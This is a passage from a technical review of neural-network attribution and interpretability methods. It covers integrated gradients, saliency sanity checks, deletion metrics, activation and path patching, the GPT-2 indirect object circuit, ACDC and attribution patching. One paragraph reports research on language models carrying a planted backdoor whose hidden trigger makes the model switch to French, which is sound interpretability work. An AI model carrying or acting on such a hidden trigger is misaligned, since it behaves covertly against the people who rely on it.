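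Another approach is to train the model to handle missing tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model. During training, a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is replaced with a special mask token, and the model learns to reconstruct them. The mask therefore represents a position with no information, and a text with some or all of its tokens masked is an ordinary input for this model. This is probably the best way so far to represent a missing token, but it requires a model trained in this way. It also solves the problem only for the baseline, because a vector halfway between the mask's embedding and a word's embedding still never occurs in training.

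### Paths through unfamiliar or flat regions

Sundararajan and colleagues objected to the Shapley value partly because it evaluates the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may look like nothing in the training data. The same objection applies to the straight-line path from baseline to input that integrated gradients uses. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which may be harmless, but the midpoint between the zero vector and a word's embedding doesn't correspond to any word.

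*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) reviews several ways to choose a better path. One progressively blurs the image instead of darkening it. Another uses a separate generative model to keep the path among realistic images. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels to which the output is least sensitive, to avoid stretches where the gradient is noisy.

Their own method starts from the network's prediction and requires no baseline image. It computes the shortest route from the predicted class probabilities to a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely. Length is measured by Fisher–Rao distance, a standard distance between distributions. The method then alters the image in small steps so that the prediction roughly follows waypoints along this route, and integrates the gradient along the resulting series of images. The scores add up to the change in the network's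 output between the original image and the last image reached, whose prediction may not be uniform.

In tests on six image classifiers, FRInGe improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and was only competitive on the other measures. It also identifies which pixels matter as the network becomes undecided, which is a slightly different question.

A path can also stay in a region where the function is flat. For AND with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (0.4, 0.4), every gradient on the line is zero, so both inputs get a score of zero. Completeness holds because the output is 0 at both ends, yet the output would be 1 if both inputs were raised to 1. The zero scores are therefore correct for the change in output between the baseline and the input, but misleading about what could change the output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026)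 describes a smooth version of the problem with the function log(1 + exp(z)). At z = −10 its slope is about 0.00005, but increasing z to 5 raises the output from almost 0 to about 5.

Pramanik and colleagues' method, HETA, adds second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. They tested it on 2,000 passages that combine an irrelevant story with the evidence for a science question, and scored each method by its attribution on the evidence minus its attribution on the story. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four language models, so it gave more weight to the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. However, under their definition, a method without negative attributions, such as HETA, cannot score above 1, so the size of its advantage is hard to interpret.

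### The baseline as part of the question

Defenders of integrated gradients reply that dependence on the baseline is not a defect. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare an attribution without a baseline to a speed without a reference object. This much seems right, because asking why a model gave "dog" a high score means asking why the score was high compared with something else, and different comparisons can have different correct answers.

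Cui and Fan's argument for using the all-zero image as the baseline is less convincing. They hold that people and models both understand an image through its pixel values, which implicitly start from zero. But zero means black only by convention, and if it meant white, the same argument would favour a white image. They also concede that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image. The attributions therefore explain how the detector's outputs for the photograph differ from its outputs for a black image, which is seldom what the user wanted to know.

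Using a matched sentence as the baseline makes the comparison clearer, but integrated gradients then reveals little about the input tokens. If the baseline replaces one "John" with "Alice", every other token is the same in both sentences and scores zero. By completeness, the changed token's score is the entire difference in output, which two forward passes would also give. The integral is more useful inside the network, where many components differ between the two runs, and researchers have applied it there to the edges between components.

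Even a well-chosen baseline leaves interactions hidden. Cui and Fan propose judging an attribution by its error, the gap between the scores and the quantity they are meant to explain. Integrated gradients has zero error on OR, AND and SUM when (0, 0) is the agreed baseline.

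## How input attributions are tested

An attribution method can satisfy axioms and still be useless. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that a method could give every pixel an equal share of the output. Its scores would satisfy completeness and implementation invariance but would not show which pixels mattered.

For years, researchers mostly judged saliency maps by eye. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph labelled "bird" looks convincing because a person would also look at the bird, even if the network relied on the sky behind it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly like its output, even though an edge detector uses no trained network.

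### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In their first test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and computed a new map after each step. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images, but such a network does no better than chance on new images.

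The weight test was run in 17 steps on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. Both tests were run on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Four measures compared the maps before and after: the rank correlation of the pixel scores, the same correlation with the scores' signs removed, a structural similarity index (SSIM) that compares local patterns, and a correlation of edge directions. Unrelated maps scored close to zero on all four.

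The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which highlights regions by multiplying the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps of guided backpropagation and GradCAM. The maps from both failing methods barely changed, no matter how many layers were random. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and for a network with entirely random weights.

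The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. After the top layers were randomized, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero, but the rank correlation of absolute values and the SSIM stayed high. The outline of the bird remained visible after several more randomization steps. For networks trained on shuffled labels, the maps still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations.

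Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. A method that used the weights to generate random noise would pass both.

### Why maps survive randomisation

Integrated gradients maps can still look like the image after a network's layers are randomised, partly because the method multiplies by the input. The pixel-by-pixel product of an image x and a random vector still looks like x, especially where much of the image is zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (x_i − x'_i). Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high. The signed rank correlation fell to near zero with or without the factor, so whether integrated gradients passes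 the test on images depends largely on the similarity measure.

On text, randomisation greatly changed the attributions from integrated gradients. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and found that the median similarity between attributions before and after randomisation was close to zero in both versions. They explain that embeddings have no visible structure to carry over, and that positive and negative terms cancel when a token's score is summed over the dimensions of its embedding. The samples were small, but the best-known criticism of integrated gradients seems to apply mainly to images.

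A network's architecture can also make outlines appear in an attribution map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, then a ReLU at each position, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. This pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient shows edges even when the filter is random.

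Gupta and Arora proposed a fix that computes gradient times input for every label and keeps a pixel's score for the chosen label only if it is the highest positive or lowest negative score for that pixel across all labels. In a randomised network, every label is about equally likely to have the highest or lowest score, so with 1,000 labels only one or two pixels in a thousand are kept. The map becomes almost blank, and the method passes the weight test. This makes the map more useful for detecting a broken network, but it isn't evidence that the pixels kept in a working network are the right ones.

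Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tasks used in sanity checks. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network and a reasonable map for a random one could both show the digit. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object in the examples shown, and both gave visibly different maps for random networks.

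This rules out interpreting the original result to mean that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. But the radiologist with the X-ray would still get the same picture from a trained network and a random one.

### Deletion and insertion

Other tests check whether the highly scored parts of the input actually matter to the output. In a deletion test, a researcher replaces pixels one after another with a neutral value, most relevant first, and records the output f after each step. The usual summary over L steps is

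average drop = (1/(L + 1)) Σ_k [f(x) − f(x with the top k pixels replaced)], for k = 1 to L

A deletion test removes the pixels rated most relevant first, and a larger drop in the model's output counts as better. If the researcher deletes the least relevant pixels first, a smaller drop is better. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most relevant pixels first, and the output should rise quickly.

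For text, researchers often use two related measures. They select a set R of highly scored tokens and compute

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Good attributions should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small sufficiency drop means R retains most of the evidence for the output, while a large drop suggests R is incomplete.

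For the three test functions at (1, 1), with R containing only x1, the results are:

| | OR | AND | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

For OR, x1 passes the sufficiency test and fails the comprehensiveness test, and for AND the results are reversed. The two inputs are interchangeable in every function, so no method could have chosen better than x1, and the differences come from how the inputs combine. On a real network, a low comprehensiveness score can likewise mean either that the attribution is bad or that the network received the same evidence twice.

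### When the metrics disagree

Tomsett and colleagues tested the metrics themselves on a network that classifies small photographs with 86% accuracy. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector by deleting up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels and replacing each with either the average colour or a random one. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked first with average colours, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, ranked first with random colours. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector among the best and gradient times input last.

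They trace part of the reversal to the replacement colour. Setting every pixel along an edge to the average colour leaves the edge visible with a different contrast, so deleting the pixels scored as relevant removes little. Maps that resemble edge detection also give low scores to large uniform areas, where deletion does little harm. Negative scores also contributed. For gradient times input and SHAP, the pixels ranked least relevant are those that supposedly count against the label, so deleting them should raise the output. But the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, and on those images the output could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 80%, both methods did better than random deletion.

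The rankings also varied from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha never exceeded 0.48, and values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods identically and 0 if the rankings agree only by chance. For SHAP, the drops from the two deletion orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. This is a problem because a large drop counts in the method's favour in one order and against it in the other. For some images, the output probably falls whichever pixels are deleted. These results show that such metrics can be unreliable, but they come from one network and one dataset, so they don't show how often this happens.

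### Retraining after removal

All deletion tests share a confound. A photograph with a hundred grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason rather than because the deleted pixels held the evidence. Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by retraining. As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the researcher computes a map for each training image, replaces the pixels ranked as most relevant, and trains a new network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate.

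The altered images are now normal training data, which removes the confound, but the test no longer measures the original network. Suppose x1 and x2 always carry the same information and the original network uses only x1. A perfect attribution gives x1 all the credit, so ROAR deletes x1. The new network then learns to use x2 and loses no accuracy, which makes the perfect attribution look worthless. ROAR also can't evaluate individual maps, only a method as a whole. Each round of deletion requires training a network from scratch.

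### Impossibility results

Another approach is to study what users can infer from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that for certain questions about a network's behaviour, methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing. The theorem assumes that the class of possible networks is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

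A one-input example shows why an attribution score may not indicate whether a slightly larger input would raise the output. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, f is rising and g is falling. Someone who knows only the score must answer "yes" with the same probability p for both functions. They are right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g, which averages to one half, the same as a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to sums of such functions, and so to many inputs.

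The result covers practical questions, such as which change would get a refused applicant a loan (known as algorithmic recourse) or whether a network relies on a spurious feature. It doesn't cover questions about the total change from the baseline, which completeness answers by definition, or networks known to be linear, where the score determines the slope. The plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, and it correctly gives 1 for f and −1 for g, though only for small changes. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that a particular trained network behaves like g. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on changed inputs, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. In the example, evaluating the function at 1.01 is enough to distinguish f from g.

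*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility theorem that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. With AND, for example, removing both inputs lowers the output by the same amount as removing either one, so no pair of scores can predict all three drops by addition. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of inputs instead, and a single score of 1 for the pair would describe AND better.

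*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, concerns rankings of correlated inputs. If two inputs, x1 and x2, are nearly identical, one network may rely on x1 and an equally accurate one on x2. A single ranking that orders every pair of inputs then can't be faithful to both networks. One way to avoid this conflict is to let such inputs tie.

The problem may already affect medical research. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from networks trained with different random seeds, although all the networks performed well. The study treats this as a failure of the attribution methods, citing implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. But networks with similar accuracy don't necessarily compute the same function.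 These networks may have relied on different parts of the heartbeat, in which case their maps should differ.

### Planted ground truth

Many of these difficulties arise because nobody knows the correct attribution. Researchers can sometimes create a known answer by adding the evidence themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does this for text classifiers. The experimenter adds tokens to the training data that give away the label, checks that the trained classifier follows them, then checks whether an attribution method ranks them at the top. For some popular methods, configurations that earlier work had dismissed did better on this test than the ones it had preferred.

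The planted answer has to be about the network, not just the data. Suppose that x1 contains a signal plus noise, and x2 contains only the same noise. The best predictor of the signal is x1 − x2, even though x2 alone is statistically unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls variables like x2 suppressors and criticises gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and deletion tests for giving them credit. That criticism is fair if the user wants to know which measurements relate to a disease, but x2 should get credit if the user wants to know what the network computes, because the prediction gets worse without it.

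The same difficulty affects a recent test for language models. Pramanik and colleagues built passages by combining an irrelevant story with the evidence for a science question, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 labeled the tokens needed for the answer. These labels show what a reader would need, but the tested model may have known the answer from training. An attribution that reflected this would score lower.

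Newer experiments plant evidence and test attribution on features, which are directions in a model's internal activations that a trained dictionary identifies. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit, so the features affected by the edit are known. It scores how well attribution ranks these features above randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP and integrated gradients both scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.51 to 0.52 when it removed something. The edits moved the measured output in the expected direction in only 70 to 77% of cases, so the features treated as correct are an imperfect standard. That can't explain the gap, because removals moved the output as expected more often than insertions did.

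*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model switch to French. A late-layer feature can score highly on gradient times activation because it helps produce French words, even though changing it doesn't control whether the model switches. The score correctly identifies a feature involved in the output, but only intervening on that feature can show whether it controls the switch.

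## Activation patching and path patching

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change. In an intervention, we make a change and measure its effect, which can reveal large contributions that cancel out in the gradient, like those of the two neurons in max(0, 5x) − max(0, 4.9x).

Activation patching is an intervention that replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The metric could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The procedure is:

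1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value. All later components compute their outputs from the altered state.
4. Subtract the metric in step 2 from the metric in step 3.

This direction is called denoising. Noising goes the other way and inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run:

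denoising effect = metric(corrupted input, component clean) − metric(corrupted input)

noising effect = metric(clean input) − metric(clean input, component corrupted)

Researchers often divide either effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted metrics, so that a value of 1 means the component accounts for the whole difference. Each component needs its own patched run, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per pair of prompts, or 144 for every token position if researchers patch each position separately.

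Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose inputs x1 and x2 are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. If the output is x1 OR x2, patching x1 has a denoising effect of 1 and a noising effect of 0. If the output is x1 AND x2, the effects are reversed. The two tests give different results because x2 is 0 during denoising and 1 during noising.

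They also give an example with components in series. Suppose that an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and that a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron fully restores the answer. The neuron's clean activation includes the effect of the head's clean output, so a late component can appear to produce the answer by itself.

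### What to put in a component's place

The replacement value affects both the size of the measured effect and what the effect means. Suppose a neuron outputs 12 on sentences about people that repeat a name and 10 on other sentences about people. Replacing an output of 12 with zero lowers it by 12, but only 2 of that is due to the repetition. Replacing it with the neuron's output on a sentence about people with no repeated name, or with its average over many such sentences, lowers it by 2.

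Inserting an average can also have a different effect from inserting a single value. Suppose a head favours "Mary" by 3 on the clean sentence and "John" by 3 on a sentence with the roles swapped. Inserting the swapped value changes the head's output by 6. Inserting the average of the two values, 0, changes it by 3, and the head may never produce that average. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report the argument that zeros and averages both take a network too far from activations it could produce, and they prefer values from a real input.

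Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output separately for each sentence template, because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Otherwise, their ablations would have removed grammatical information as well as information about names.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a whole component measures the combined effect of all its routes to the output. To see what this can hide, take a sender A, an intermediate component B that reads A, and an output Y that reads both. Let a and b be the outputs of A and B, with

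b = 2a and Y = 3a − b

The value a is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The direct effect of A is its effect along the edge A → Y, and its indirect effect is the one along the path A → B → Y.

| Corrupted route | a as read by Y | b | Y | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| A → Y | 0 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| A → B → Y | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

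Activation patching on A gives only the last row, a total effect of 1. This small total combines a direct effect of 3 with an effect of −2 through B. The two effects add up to the total because this graph is linear, unlike real networks.

Path patching measures such routes separately by patching only chosen edges and holding the other routes at their original values. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads. The researcher chooses a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which is either an input to a later head (its queries, keys or values) or the final state of the residual stream. The algorithm takes four runs:

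1. Run the network on the clean input and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run it on the clean input once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the metric.

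Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. In the small graph, with A as the sender and Y as the receiver, b stays at 2 and the algorithm returns 3, the direct effect of A on Y.

Which effects count as direct depends on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations in the third run, so their direct effects include routes through MLPs. Freezing the MLPs too could give a different number for the same pair of heads.

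Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. The residual network y = x + f1(x) + f2(x + f1(x)) becomes

y = x_a + f1(x_b) + f2(x_c + f1(x_d))

A researcher can now corrupt each copy separately. Let f1(x) = x and f2(z) = max(0, z − 1), as in the earlier example, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The output is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting any single copy lowers the output by 1, so the four noising effects add up to 4. The denoising effects are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. Neither total equals 3, because f2 outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are clean.

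Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use this to test claims that only certain paths matter. They give all the other paths a corrupted input and compute

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output) / (average change when every path is corrupted)

They applied the test to induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. For example, after "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the next word should be "bad". In the standard account, a head in an early layer copies "so" to the position of "bad". An induction head in a later layer matches the current "so" to that copy, attends to "bad" and raises its logit.

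Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account on a very small model, a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using 100,000 text extracts and measuring absolute changes in the loss. The paths in the standard account explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed. Adding paths through other first-layer heads at the same positions raised this to 48.6%.

### How the indirect object circuit was found

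Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". They first made each head a sender and the final residual stream the receiver, using corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Corrupting three of them lowered the logit difference considerably, and corrupting two others raised it.

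Wang and colleagues called the three helpful heads name movers. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the internal representations of various names through the heads' value and output matrices. The original name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

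They then asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", and used the name movers' queries as the receiver. This turned up four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). Repeating the search with the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receiver led to heads that detect the repeated name, and further searches through keys completed the chain. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, listed here by layer and head number, both counted from 0:

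| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the position of the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
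| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to supply the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. They patched in outputs from sentences that kept, reversed or randomised each signal. The resulting logit difference was approximately

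2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The mean error was 7% of the original logit difference. The two signals therefore contribute almost additively here, and position matters more than twice as much as the name.

The original search missed the backup name movers because they have little direct effect while the name movers are intact. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating all three name movers at once to check for missing copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to break down. A second round of path patching, on the ablated network, showed that other heads were supplying the name. The eight in the table were those with a direct effect above 2% that did not already belong to another group. Only four of them closely resemble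 the name movers.

The circuit also depends on MLPs that Wang and colleagues left intact and did not explain. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit.

### Corruption methods and metrics

Zhang and Nanda repeated part of this search with plain activation patching and varied the corruption. Symmetric token replacement changed the second "John" to "Mary", which gives another valid sentence with the opposite answer. Gaussian noise added random numbers to the embedding of that word, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right name as the metric, they detected:

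| Group (main heads only) | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method detected 6 of the 13 heads, but not the same 6. Gaussian noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

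Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts how the network normally works. On clean sentences, the name movers gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement produced the same pattern with the names' roles swapped, but with noise the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement and about half of it after noise. This is good evidence for one task in one small model, and Zhang and Nanda call it tentative.

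The choice of corruption also affects a well-known claim about where models recall facts. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise to argue that MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve them. Zhang and Nanda used noise to reproduce the peak in patching effect at these layers in GPT-2 XL, but it largely disappeared when they replaced tokens instead. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on the setup. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

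The choice of metric can make a component undetectable. After token replacement, the correct name from the original prompt had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as detected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable. Both were detectable with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

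Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement and the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness in the logit difference. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the network can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Looking at the correct and wrong answers' logits separately helps detect this.

Even with the recommended methods, the researcher has to choose which word to corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead of the repeated one, almost every combination of methods detected all three name movers.

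### Activations the network never produces

A patched network can be in an unrealistic state even when the inserted activation comes from a real input, because that activation may never have occurred together with the activations around it. The problem is more serious when a researcher patches only part of a component's activation.

Subspace patching does this to find out which direction within a component encodes a feature. For a direction v of length 1, the patch from prompt A into prompt B is

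patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations on v. A common way to find v is to search by gradient descent for a direction whose patch changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can find a direction that the network does not use to carry the feature.

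Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (p, q), and later components use only q. The component outputs (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching its whole output from A into B doesn't affect the network's output, because q is 0 on both prompts. Patching only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 does change the network's output. The projections onto v are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activation and gives (0, 1). This makes it look as though the component passes information about the prompt to later layers, even though q is the same on both prompts.

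Makelov and colleagues call p's direction disconnected, because it differs between the prompts but cannot affect the output. They call q's direction dormant, because it can affect the output but does not differ between the prompts. A direction that combines the two passes the patching test. MLPs offer many opportunities for such combinations. GPT-2 small's MLPs have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of their activation dimensions are disconnected.

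Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect object task. They searched one MLP and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, even though that MLP contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also showed that changing a stored fact by making a simple edit to a layer's weights is approximately equivalent to patching one direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant direction in a layer that does not store the fact. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers where patching had not located them.

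A defender of subspace patching can reply that the direction is real. In the example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1) and the opposite effect. The component could therefore contain two pathways that both carry the distinction but normally cancel, and the patch would separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs but consider it implausible, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

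Their argument against exact cancellation in one MLP after another seems persuasive. Partial cancellation is harder to rule out, since the negative name movers do oppose the name movers. A useful check is to remove the disconnected part of v and patch again. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), and the effect disappears because the prompts do not differ along that direction.

Makelov and colleagues still accept some uses of subspace patching. They found a direction for the same position information at a place where the known circuit carries it, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They also argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite this work and a 2026 paper by Grant and colleagues for the broader point that how researchers construct an intervention can explain some puzzling patching results.

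### Pruning edges automatically

Wang and colleagues had to decide at each step which heads to investigate next. Conmy and colleagues automated this part of the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge at a time with its corrupted value and removes the edge permanently if

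D(full network, graph without the edge) − D(full network, current graph) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. Removed edges keep their corrupted values in all later tests. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included every type of component they had described.

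ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It never found the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, presumably because removing a head that lowers the logit difference improves the score. When the metric was the divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, even though the divergence penalises changes in either direction.

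The order of the tests can also matter. If x1 and x2 feed an OR gate, corrupting x1 first doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes it. Corrupting x2 then does change the output, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, ACDC would keep x1 and remove x2. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

ACDC also takes a lot of compute because it tests every edge separately, running the network on the whole set of prompts each time. GPT-2 small requires about 32,000 tests, which cannot all run at the same time because each one depends on which edges the earlier tests removed. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a model with ten times as many heads and MLPs would need about a hundred times as many tests, each on a larger network. Gradients can estimate the effects of all the edges at once, but the estimates can be wrong where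 the network is strongly nonlinear.

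## Attribution patching: estimating every component's effect from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, so it becomes impractical when the components are small. Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion components on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron at each token position counts separately (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Testing them all on one pair of prompts would take a month, even at a thousand forward passes per second.

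Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects from gradients. Let z be a component's activation on the clean input, z' its activation on the corrupted input, and M(z) the metric as a function of this one activation. Patching changes the metric by

Δ = M(z') − M(z)

which is the noising effect with its sign reversed. The first-order Taylor expansion around z treats M as a linear function whose slopes are the gradient:

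Δ ≈ (z' − z) · ∇M(z)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A forward pass on the corrupted input supplies z' for every component, a forward pass on the clean input supplies z, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. Three passes thus replace billions.

Attribution patching's estimates are exact on the three test functions, because each function is linear between the clean state and the state with one input corrupted. It therefore gives each input the same noising effect as activation patching: 0 for OR, 1 for AND and 1/2 for SUM.

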